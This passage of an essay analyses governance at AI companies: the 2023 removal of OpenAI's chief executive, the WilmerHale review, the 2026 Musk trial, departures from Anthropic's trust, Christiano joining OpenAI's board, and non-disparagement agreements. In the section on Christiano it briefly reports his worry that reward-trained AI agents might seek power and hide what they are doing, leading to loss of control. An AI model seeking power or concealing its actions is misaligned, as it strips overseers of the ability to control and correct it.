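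The directors had badly misjudged how people would react. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Legitimacy in one sense means acceptance by those affected, and within three days the board had lost that acceptance among nearly all of OpenAI's staff. But the staff were not neutral, because many owned shares they hoped to sell in a forthcoming deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, and those shares would have been worth far less if the company had collapsed. Sutskever denied that he had worried about his own stake, which was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. Fortune (2023) reported that investors led by Microsoft also pressed for Altman's return. The nonprofit existed to serve the public, which had no way to accept or reject the decision.

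The directors also gave the staff little reason to support them. An employee who read on Friday that Altman had not been candid could not tell whether he had hidden a dangerous model or a minor disagreement. By Monday, that employee had heard from Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in detail but still knew almost nothing about the board's case.

### WilmerHale's review

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to examine the events surrounding Altman's removal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the review, a few paragraphs long, and announced that the board had full confidence in Altman.

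The lawyers found that the old board had broad discretion to dismiss Altman and had acted within it, and that its public statement accurately described its reasons. They also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The decision could still have been right despite that finding, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when no rule requires it to.

They were more critical of the procedure. The directors had shortened the timetable and had not warned the people most affected, investigated fully, or let Altman respond to their concerns. These are failures of notice and evidence, two of the main elements of fair procedure. They left the directors less able to find out whether the accusations were true and less able to persuade anyone else, though this doesn't show that the accusations were false.

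WilmerHale's inquiry had some of the same weaknesses. Taylor and Summers oversaw it, and both had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back. A finding that he should not have returned would have undone that settlement. Sutskever said that he had no reason to doubt their independence but was too far removed to judge the investigation.

The New Yorker reported that the firm apparently produced no written report, and Tech Brew repeated this. Altman believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said the doubts about the report could lead to another investigation.

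Mowshowitz concludes from the New Yorker's account that the inquiry looked for specific crimes and ignored Altman's wider conduct, and he calls it "mostly fake". This seems too harsh for a review that involved dozens of interviews and criticised one side's procedure while upholding its authority. But OpenAI could rebut him much more easily with a report to show people. Directors' memories are a poor substitute for a report because directors leave. Summers, for example, resigned in November 2025 after lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Bloomberg Government's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025).

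The record of an earlier OpenAI board vote is disputed. In 2019, when the company was creating its profit-making arm, Karnofsky, then a director, objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit. The New Yorker reported that notes from the time show him voting against it, but the minutes record an abstention. A lawyer for the board had warned that a dissenting vote might prompt questions about the new structure. OpenAI says that several employees remember him abstaining. Whichever account is correct, a director who dissents should read the minutes before the board approves them.

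### The call with Anthropic

The weekend after the dismissal, the remaining directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of the combined company. Sutskever said in his deposition that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board. He recalled that Anthropic was excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles that quickly ended the talks. He said he was "very unhappy" about the proposal and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

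After the deposition came out, Toner publicly denied that she had made the call happen and disagreed that directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger. Sutskever had testified that he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her, though Marketing AI Institute wrongly reported that he had identified her as the person who suggested the merger. He and Toner do flatly disagree about how the other directors felt, and the public has little evidence beyond their memories of a chaotic weekend.

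In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer suggested a motive by having Sutskever confirm Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's ties to both Open Philanthropy and Daniela Amodei. As with the accusations against safety groups in Washington, these shared connections do not prove a plan. The directors had just lost their chief executive and needed someone capable of running an AI company. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and shared many of the directors' concerns.

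Even so, talking to Anthropic before explaining the dismissal to their own staff was a serious mistake if the directors wanted people to trust their motives. An employee who learned that they were discussing a takeover by OpenAI's closest rival could reasonably have wondered if this had been the plan all along. The directors could have asked an outside adviser to approach several possible partners, and told the staff about it.

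### Whether safety was the reason

The dismissal set off speculation that Sutskever had seen something frightening in OpenAI's laboratories. Musk publicly asked what had scared Sutskever enough to act. WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and found that the decision did not stem from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. Taylor and Summers later wrote in *The Economist* that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" made it necessary to replace Altman.

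WilmerHale's list omits the directors' actual complaint, which was about what Altman told the board. Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Altman rejected such descriptions on the witness stand and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

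The directors can therefore accept WilmerHale's finding and still say that safety was the underlying reason. Part-time directors cannot test AI models themselves, so they depend on the chief executive to tell them which models the company is about to release and what the tests found. A chief executive who misleads them also prevents them from overseeing safety. McCauley said that the directors' doubts were growing when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some of them thought Altman's job "entrusted him with the future of humanity" and that he could not be trusted with it.

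Honesty and safety overlapped in the claim about GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. Schizer testified that if this were true, a board could not tolerate it, even if the model turned out to be harmless. But his opinion depended on facts that the lawyers still had to prove, and Sutskever had already admitted that he did not know whether a review took place.

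If safety was only the underlying reason, the hurry is harder to justify. If directors learned on a Thursday that their company would release a dangerous model on Saturday, they would have to act before hearing from everyone. The OpenAI directors faced no such deadline, and their case for speed rested almost entirely on the fear that Altman would find out. Sutskever had been worried for at least a year, and another two weeks would probably have made little difference to the danger from OpenAI's models.

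### A chief executive who can fight back

Toner defended the secrecy in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that as soon as Altman suspected the board might act against him, he would have done everything he could to undermine it and prevent a vote. The directors had therefore told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers. She also complained that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*.

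The fear was reasonable. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Sutskever, who provided the fourth vote against Altman, had therefore recently been willing to help remove one of the other three directors who voted against him. Altman needed to win over only one director, and Sutskever changed sides within three days.

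But the secrecy achieved little beyond getting the directors to a vote. It couldn't stop Altman from calling employees and investors afterwards, and it meant that many of them got their first detailed account from him. A director planning to remove a powerful chief executive has to worry as much about the week after the vote as about the week before it.

Giving the accused a hearing is valuable even when the accusers are sure they are right. Altman might have produced a record showing that GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its review, or given an answer that the directors could prove was false. Either would have helped the directors. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution normally requires that public employees with a right to keep their jobs get a chance to respond before dismissal. If keeping them at work would be hazardous, the employer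 can suspend them with pay in the meantime. The ruling doesn't apply to private companies, but OpenAI's directors could have followed the same procedure.

The directors who removed Altman could have met in secret, voted to put him on paid leave for two weeks, and given him the accusations in writing that afternoon. An outside lawyer would have heard his answers and interviewed the witnesses before the board made a final decision. The board would not have had to warn him before the first vote. Altman might have rallied the staff during his leave, as he did after his dismissal. But employees would have found it harder to justify resigning over an inquiry due to finish in two weeks, and the board could have kept him without backing down.

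The directors could also have checked more of the evidence beforehand, although each interview risked alerting Altman. If each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, two interviews would have exposed the plan 19% of the time, and eight would have exposed it 57% of the time. Because the risk grew with each interview, the directors had reason to choose witnesses carefully and use documents where possible. A director could have asked for the safety review records of several recent models as a matter of routine, without mentioning Altman or Murati.

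Some steps would have cost nothing in secrecy, because the board could have taken them after the vote:

- It could have briefed Microsoft and OpenAI's senior executives properly before publishing the announcement.
- It could have published two or three examples that the directors knew at first hand. The story about ChatGPT and Twitter would have exposed no confidential source.
- It could have chosen an interim chief executive who knew the reasons for the dismissal and had agreed to defend it. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, but she was soon exchanging messages with Altman about how things were going and signed the letter demanding that the board resign.

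The examples would have been especially useful. The board may have had good reasons to protect Murati and other employees who had complained in confidence, but directors are free to describe how a chief executive treated the board. Toner did so six months later, when her account could no longer affect the outcome.

A procedure agreed in advance would have helped most. A board can tell every incoming chief executive that complaints about them will go to the independent directors, who may investigate in confidence. It can also promise that the chief executive will hear the accusations before any final decision. The investigation would still be secret, but the chief executive would have accepted that possibility when taking the job. Such a procedure would also pass Christiano's test of choosing as if everyone knew what kind of person you were, since few people would refuse to work with a board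 known to act this way. Altman could still have objected to the result, but he would have found it harder to call it a coup.

### What the trial decided

Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly. He wanted the court to remove both men from their posts, and his lawyers used the events of 2023 to attack Altman's honesty. Jurors heard from Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, so the trial became the fullest public examination of the dismissal.

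On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

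The verdict settled nothing about Altman's removal in November 2023. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* noted that the case ended before the jurors could consider its merits. They did not decide whether Altman had lied to the board or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Nor did they reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Even if Musk had won outright, that would not have shown that the directors acted fairly, because he was suing over OpenAI's change of purpose and the jury had no reason to rule on how the board should have treated Altman.

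The testimony is still useful because witnesses gave it under oath and opposing lawyers could challenge it. But most of the witnesses had something to protect. Sutskever owned a large stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyer. Toner and McCauley were defending the most controversial decision of their careers, and Altman was defending his job.

### The rules afterwards

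OpenAI changed some of its governance in March 2024, when it published WilmerHale's findings. The board adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy. It also created a hotline for anonymous reports from employees and contractors, and more committees, including one for OpenAI's mission and strategy. Altman rejoined the board, along with three new directors who had experience running or advising large organisations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then head of the delivery company Instacart.

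The hotline addresses one weakness of the old system. In 2023, complaints about Altman reached the directors through private conversations and a disappearing email. An employee can now report a concern without first finding a sympathetic director, and several independent reports would be much better evidence than one executive's screenshots. The experienced directors address the weakness that Sutskever identified. A larger board is also less likely to depend on a single vote.

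The changes OpenAI announced did not set out how the board should investigate or dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI mentioned no right to a hearing, no rule about suspension and no duty to keep a written record of an inquiry. The new board may also be less willing than the old one to use its authority. Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker's investigation, described the new board as filled with Altman's allies. The New Yorker also reported that after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, all but one of the nonprofit's directors sat on the board of the business they were supposed to oversee. Later appointees, including Christiano in 2026, have stronger safety credentials. But if they come to distrust what the chief executive tells them, they will face much the same choice between warning him and surprising him, unless the board has privately agreed on a procedure.

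## Recusal and giving up roles

A person with a conflict of interest gives up the least through recusal, which means standing aside from a decision. A foundation officer whose brother runs one of two hundred grantees can leave that grant to a colleague and carry on with the rest. Leaving a post is a larger sacrifice, because the person loses every later vote as well, but it may be the only remedy when the conflict affects most of the work. If the officer's wife runs a leading AI company, almost any grant for AI safety could help or hurt her business, and an officer who stood aside each time would have little left to do. The largest sacrifice is to turn down or surrender power that one could have held without breaking any rule. Several advocates have resigned from posts because of a conflict, but few have given up power that they were free to keep.

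### Departures from Anthropic's trust

Two of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had left by the spring of 2024. Matheny, the head of RAND, stepped down in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic gave both explanations in a note that appears in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024).

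Recusal would have been a poor substitute in either case. RAND had just helped the White House draft rules for developers of the most powerful models, and the institute that Christiano joined existed to test such models. A head of AI safety who recused himself from every matter involving Anthropic would have been unable to do much of the job.

The trust lost the two people whom Stein-Perlman regarded as its AI safety experts just before it gained the power to elect more of Anthropic's five directors. At the time it elected one, and it was due to elect two from July 2024 and three from November. Anthropic said the trustees would choose replacements "in due course", but both seats were still empty in March 2025. The trustees could have avoided the gap by agreeing on possible successors before anyone needed to leave.

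Anthropic also did too little to publicise Matheny's departure, and stepping down can't reassure people who haven't heard about it. Stein-Perlman followed the trust closely but still assumed in late May 2024 that Matheny was a trustee, and Senator Cruz made the same mistake in his letter to RAND months later.

Cuéllar's departure in 2026 raised a different problem. He joined the trust in January, according to Anthropic (2026), and left that summer to run the company's policy work and government relations. He could hardly have kept both roles, since trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But resigning deals only with later conflicts, and a trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason to please its executives while still on the trust. There is no evidence that this influenced Cuéllar. Anthropic mentioned no waiting period when it announced the move. A rule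 that trustees can't work for the company until a year after they leave the trust would weaken this incentive.

### Open Philanthropy's board seats

Karnofsky held Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He left because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. In September 2021, OpenAI (2021) announced that Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, was joining the board. Some people have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her, but the only evidence they have offered is her old job.

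Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board while his wife, Daniela Amodei, was a vice-president there, and left once she was working for a rival. A company has an obvious reason to fear that a director will favour a competitor, but the public has at least as much reason to worry that a director may go easy on a spouse in management.

One forum commenter later called the seat probably one of the AI safety community's most important assets and was surprised that nobody seemed to have fought to keep it. Open Philanthropy lost its formal place on the board when Karnofsky left, but the board still had people who worried about catastrophe. Toner, who shared many of the foundation's concerns, later cast one of the four votes to dismiss Altman.

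The foundation's other board seat was at Anthropic. Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's grants on AI governance, left Anthropic's board in May 2024 to focus on his foundation work, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. He said that being a director conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. This puzzled critics, who thought the foundation mostly paid for policy work that Anthropic also supported, such as research on testing models. They also thought the board seat mattered more than his job, and pointed out that a colleague with similar views could have replaced him.

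Replacing Muehlhauser with a colleague would not have solved the problem, because the foundation had the same conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy would still have been funding advice on AI law while its representative helped govern a company subject to that law. It also had little to lose by giving up the seat, which the trust was due to take over in July.

Resigning can move a conflict of interest to the next job. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, but kept his seat on the foundation's board. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that people were confused about his role in grants, and that this mattered more because he was "married to the President of a major AI company". A reader replied that his wife's shares were, if anything, more worrying in a job that might influence national policy, and asked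 if the couple would sell them. Karnofsky answered that the decision was his wife's, that she did not currently plan to sell them all, and that the shares carried important voting rights. The following January he joined the company, Anthropic, which strengthened a tie that had been part of his reason for leaving two posts.

### Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining OpenAI. In 2024 Christiano had left Anthropic's trust to work for the government, but this time he kept his job as a federal adviser and promised to recuse himself from parts of it.

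He has promised to stay out of all model evaluations at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), not just OpenAI matters. This is sensible because a harsh verdict on a competitor's model would also help OpenAI. He says he owned no OpenAI shares when he entered government and owns none now, so he has no obvious stake in the company's share price.

The terms still leave some difficulties:

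- CAISI's main work is evaluating models, and Christiano is one of the best-qualified people in government to do it. The recusal protects CAISI's evaluations from bias by depriving them of his help.
- He may know things about rival companies' models from his earlier work at CAISI. Standing aside from future evaluations doesn't make him forget them.
- A technical standard for all developers affects OpenAI as much as a decision about OpenAI alone. The OpenAI Foundation did not say whether he would treat such a standard as related to the company.
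- The promise covers only his government work. It doesn't say what he will do when OpenAI's directors discuss how to deal with CAISI.

Christiano could have removed most of these difficulties by leaving the government. The best argument for staying is that government institutes struggle to keep experts, and CAISI may be better off with part of his time than with none. Outsiders would need to know what he still does there to judge that, so CAISI could publish a short list of the subjects he works on.

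In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices", and that people should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify from outside. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He apparently expects the danger to grow, since a steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years. He warned, however, that the numbers were subjective and did not come from a precise model.

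Christiano's main fear was that AI would soon automate AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might fully automate this work within 18 months. Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years, but that in the six months after full automation, the field could make more algorithmic progress than in nearly a decade. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If companies built superintelligent systems this way, he expected people to lose control of them permanently and thought most people could die. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

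The seat carries real authority on paper. A commenter on the statement quoted an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general that lets the Foundation's safety committee demand precautions "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation must also give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. But another commenter noted that most of the extinction risk comes from training models and running them inside the company, and Christiano's own account of automated research describes that kind of danger. The quoted passage mentions stopping a release but not a training run, so the committee's authority is clearest at release, which may be too late.

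### Ngo's objection

Ngo responded to Christiano's appointment by resigning his membership of Constellation, an AI safety research centre, because he thought Christiano had more influence on its strategy than anyone else. In his comment on the statement, Ngo argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety field, and that its members could not resist this without talking honestly about the companies. He interpreted the appointment as a commitment by Christiano not to talk honestly about them.

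Christiano's statement is some evidence against that. He had just told the public that the company he was joining was not on track to make its technology acceptably safe. But he criticized the whole industry and named no particular failure at OpenAI. One commenter pointed out that he had softened his tone because he was now a director, and thought readers should allow for that. Another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing, perhaps because he now thought the danger was closer. Readers also raised the non-disparagement agreement he had signed on leaving OpenAI in 2021, which he had never mentioned publicly.

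Another commenter replied to Ngo that Christiano had already given up his public voice when he entered government, and had largely stopped posting on LessWrong. In this commenter's view, some thoughtful people should join powerful institutions and argue with them in private, while others stay independent and speak freely. Someone else asked why everyone accepted that a person had to choose between the two, and wondered whose writing could now replace Christiano's.

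This division of labour is reasonable if people know who has taken which role. An independent researcher can say that OpenAI released a model too early, and a director can vote to delay the next one. The arrangement fails if the public mistakes the director's silence for approval, or if so many respected experts join companies that few remain outside to criticise them. Ngo's departure from Constellation made his disagreement more visible, though he gave up much less than a board seat.

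### Staying inside or resigning

Coxon gave up more, including his unvested Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's value, as he put it in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He urged researchers at other AI companies to follow him, according to Fortune (2026). His resignation started a debate on LessWrong about whether employees who object to their company's work should resign too.

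One contributor argued that researchers should stay, refuse to do anything harmful, and let the company fire them, because a firm that dismissed a respected researcher for acting on moral grounds would lose the trust of colleagues and investors. The contributor added that researchers who stayed would keep the position from someone with fewer scruples and show their sincerity by accepting daily discomfort. An OpenAI employee partly supported this view, having joined with a private commitment not to work on anything harmful, including making AI more capable. But this employee had started with a relaxed manager and an established reputation, and thought the experience was probably unusual.

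Others thought a rich company would move the objector to a harmless job and wait for a mistake that justified dismissal. Someone who resigns can instead choose when to leave and prepare an explanation. Outsiders can also confirm that a person has left, but they can't easily check whether someone who stayed is refusing work or has found an excuse to keep a large salary. Many safety researchers are also never given an obviously wrong task to refuse. They work on something useful while the company does what they object to.

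Coxon's case favours resignation, at least as a way of informing the public. It prompted Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, to say publicly that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger said this while still employed there, which shows that people can also speak frankly without resigning. Later resignations may achieve less, because journalists will have less reason to cover them than they had to cover the first researcher to become famous this way.

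Open refusal puts pressure on a company without deceiving it. One contributor suggested secretly slowing projects down instead, but that would require lying to colleagues for months or years, and employers who discovered it would have good reason to distrust anyone who worried about AI risk.

Jonathan Pinckney and Claire Trilling's research on democratic backsliding gives some support for refusing to cooperate. They studied people inside institutions that elected leaders were using to weaken democracy. Refusal succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 33% for verbal protest. The sample was small, and people may have refused mainly where they already expected to win. An AI company can also replace a researcher more easily than a government can replace its courts or civil service. The figures are a reason to take refusal seriously, but they are not enough to decide whether a particular employee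 should refuse.

Another danger of staying is that an employee who fears alienating the company may stay in order to exert influence and gradually lose the wish to use it. Ngo's own career illustrates this. He joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024, telling colleagues that it had become "harder for me to trust that my work here would benefit the world", as Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported. While writing *What just happened?*, he found that he had once voted down a forum post criticising the safety field's closeness to AI companies. He thinks he did it because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he was horrified to be reminded of it.

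Directors have a better case for staying than researchers do. Nobody can move a director to a job without influence, and a seat on OpenAI's safety committee comes with a say in whether the company releases a model. If Christiano left, his successor might be less worried about AI risk and know less about it. But directors also have to keep more secrets, and their presence does more for a company's reputation.

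How much a director's presence should reassure people depends on what would make the director resign. Suppose you think a company is as likely to be reckless as careful. If the director would resign from a reckless company 80% of the time and from a careful one only 5% of the time, then the fact that the director has stayed moves the odds to 0.95 to 0.20, or nearly 5 to 1 in favour of careful. If the director would resign from a reckless company only 10% of the time, the odds are 0.95 to 0.90, barely better than even. The public gets a false sense of safety when it wrongly assumes that the director would probably resign from a reckless company.

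### Restraint that nobody sees

People who never take a powerful job, or never publish a dangerous idea, get much less attention than people who resign. Ngo praised one example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's policy of keeping its research private by default. A research group that does this gives up scientific credit, criticism from other experts, and papers that might attract staff and donors. Ngo also mentions Janus, an independent researcher who knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting better answers from a model by having it reason in steps) more than a year before it became common. Ngo understands that she did not publicise it widely because she worried about accelerating progress.

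Ngo finds it notable that the people who made these sacrifices had few resources. But outsiders can't distinguish a group that withheld something important from one that had nothing important to publish. The member of the Prague group who commented on his essay wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". The group had withheld ideas including giving language models a place to write out their reasoning and software to help them act on their own, both of which later became central to AI agents.

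The commenter thought most people could not keep following Ngo's advice because it brought no reward. In the commenter's view, people rarely decide to do harm for money. Their beliefs shift until the profitable choice seems harmless or even helpful, and clever people invent better justifications. The commenter therefore wanted to change the rewards rather than rely on people to make sacrifices. Another researcher disagreed, saying that he could probably earn ten times as much by making AI more capable but would much rather not die. He had trained himself to treat his attraction to status as a warning that he was about to fool himself. The commenter accepted that some people could do this, but knew of only a few dozen.

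Ngo replied that he was trying to improve the conduct of a few leaders, whose example would make restraint easier for others. That would help, but funders could also reward restraint directly if they could verify it. A researcher who decides not to publish an idea could deposit a dated, sealed description with a trusted third party, to be opened once someone else has published the same idea, which would prove that the researcher had it first. People could still cheat by depositing hundreds of vague ideas and revealing the few that turned out well, so the third party would have to record how many each person had submitted.

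### Leaving under a rule

Most of the advocates who gave up posts cited a conflict of interest as the reason. It is harder to find one who left because of a rule that predated the conflict.

| Who left, and when | Reason given | Rule already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, OpenAI's board, 2021 | His wife had helped to start a competitor | A director's general duty of loyalty to the company |
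| Matheny, Anthropic's trust, December 2023 | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work | None cited |
| Christiano, Anthropic's trust, April 2024 | A job at the US AI Safety Institute | Federal conflict-of-interest law, which would probably have kept him off Anthropic matters |
| Muehlhauser, Anthropic's board, May 2024 | Conflict with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy | None cited |
| Cuéllar, Anthropic's trust, summer 2026 | A job at Anthropic | Anthropic's promise that trustees have no financial interest in it |

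Cuéllar, who left for an executive job, is the clearest example of someone who had to leave under a rule set beforehand. The law required Christiano only to stand aside from certain matters, so he did more than he had to by leaving the trust altogether. Matheny and Muehlhauser left after Politico had drawn attention to their organisations' ties to Anthropic. The timing suggests that publicity may have played a part, although both men had a sound reason to leave anyway. The directors who left OpenAI's board in November 2023 plainly did so under pressure.

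None of these people is known to have said in advance what would make them resign. Someone about to join an AI company can do so, and can also make it easier to follow through. In a forum discussion about taking such jobs, one contributor suggested publicly naming the developments that would lead you to reconsider, living well below your new salary, and keeping friends outside the company. Leaving is much harder for someone who has spent their salary and has no friends elsewhere.

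As a director, Christiano could similarly say now that he will resign if OpenAI weakens the safety committee's power to stop a release, or if executives refuse to give him test results he asks for. If he later resigned without explanation, people would have a good idea of what had gone wrong, and he would not have had to reveal anything confidential.

If a director publishes conditions for resigning, executives might take care to stop just short of meeting them, and the director might have to leave when a careful vote mattered most. Christiano could reduce the second risk by promising to either resign or explain publicly why he was staying. He would keep some freedom to use his judgment, but he couldn't quietly get used to something he had once considered intolerable.

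## Freedom to criticise an employer or funder

A director who promises to explain a resignation must be free to do so. Many people who left OpenAI before May 2024 had given up that freedom by signing a contract never to criticise the company or mention the contract. The rule for advocates is to refuse a post or money on terms that would stop them from warning others, and to tell people if they have already accepted such terms.

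The rule allows ordinary confidentiality. A non-disclosure agreement protects information, such as the design of a model, and someone who signs one can still criticise the company using public facts. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even that criticism, because it protects the company's reputation. It might prevent a former researcher from saying that the company's published safety plan is inadequate.

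### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became theirs, over several years. The contract they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose even their vested equity. A general release is usually a waiver of legal claims, so a new employee could have read the contract carefully and expected nothing worse.

The document OpenAI sent them when they left went much further. It included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, a duty not to interfere with its relationships with investors and suppliers, and a requirement to keep the document secret. "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it," Kelsey Piper wrote in the first of two Vox stories quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. For the second story, Vox reviewed hundreds of pages of leaked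 documents and found two cases in which the offer expired after seven days, with possibly millions of dollars at stake.

OpenAI could also pressure people by excluding them from share sales. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could sell them only at occasional sales that the company arranged. Someone who was excluded could keep their equity but be unable to sell it. One former employee, quoted by Fortune (2024), had signed "for no other reason" than to avoid losing their equity.

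The secrecy did more damage than the promise not to criticise. Suppose ten respected researchers have left a company and none has criticised it. If each would speak out 30% of the time after leaving a reckless company and 5% of the time after leaving a careful one, all ten would stay silent about 3% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. Their silence would be about 21 times as likely if the company were careful. But if all ten have signed a contract that keeps them quiet whatever they think, their silence is no evidence about the company. People will still find it very reassuring unless they know about the contract.

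The agreements may also have affected the fight over Altman in November 2023. Former employees who could have supported the directors' account of him had promised not to disparage the company, and the public did not know about those promises. No one can know how many would otherwise have spoken, or whether speaking would have mattered to staff who were worried about their shares.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

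Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He is the first former employee publicly known to have refused. He still had to keep the company's secrets, but he could say that the agreement existed.

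Piper's first story appeared on 17 May 2024. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Business Insider reported that Piper then found he had signed incorporation documents in April 2023 for the company that handled OpenAI's equity. Those documents gave the company sweeping powers over people's shares. Altman may have signed them without reading every clause, but OpenAI also said that it had noticed the problem in February 2024, and it was still sending out papers with similar language at the end of April.

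OpenAI did not have to carry out its threat to departing employees' vested equity for the threat to work, because an employee with a week to decide could not know that the company would back down. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity in this way was "egregious and unusual".

Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement, so Kokotajlo presumably kept his. The company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual. Piper thought this exception covered Sutskever and probably the OpenAI veterans who lead Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. If she was right, Anthropic's leaders may still be contractually barred from disparaging OpenAI.

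Anthropic had used similar clauses on a smaller scale. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. He added that people were free to reveal that they had signed, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic and now worked at Google DeepMind, replied that his own agreement had clearly barred him from mentioning it. Anthropic had since released him.

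That October, Anthropic adopted the rule by adding a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause. But Anthropic can revise that policy, so former employees would be safer with the same promise in their contracts, which the company can't change without their consent.

### What Christiano signed

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from soon after the reversal, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements and counted only five who had publicly reported their release. The title refers to a "warrant canary", a notice that a company has never received a secret government demand for data, which the company takes down if it receives one. Similarly, if most former employees say they are free to speak, readers will notice anyone who doesn't say so.

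The post named several people who might have signed and had gone on to jobs in AI policy or safety testing, including Christiano, who was head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He did not discuss the matter publicly until September 2026, when a reader asked about it in the LessWrong thread on his appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board. He confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement when he left in 2021, and gave a timeline and his analysis of what had gone wrong. He also disagreed with the legal and practical analysis in a summary of the agreement that another reader had cited.

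One commenter who had shared the reader's concern found Christiano's explanation reasonable. Another took his long silence as a sign that he might not blow the whistle when he needed to. His silence before May 2024 is easier to excuse, since admitting that he had signed would itself have broken the agreement. After that, the agreements were public knowledge and OpenAI was releasing people from them, while he was helping to run a government body that would test OpenAI's models. He had no OpenAI shares for the company to threaten, which reduces the conflict of interest, but the public couldn't have known that either. He could have settled the question with a one-sentence statement in the summer of 2024.

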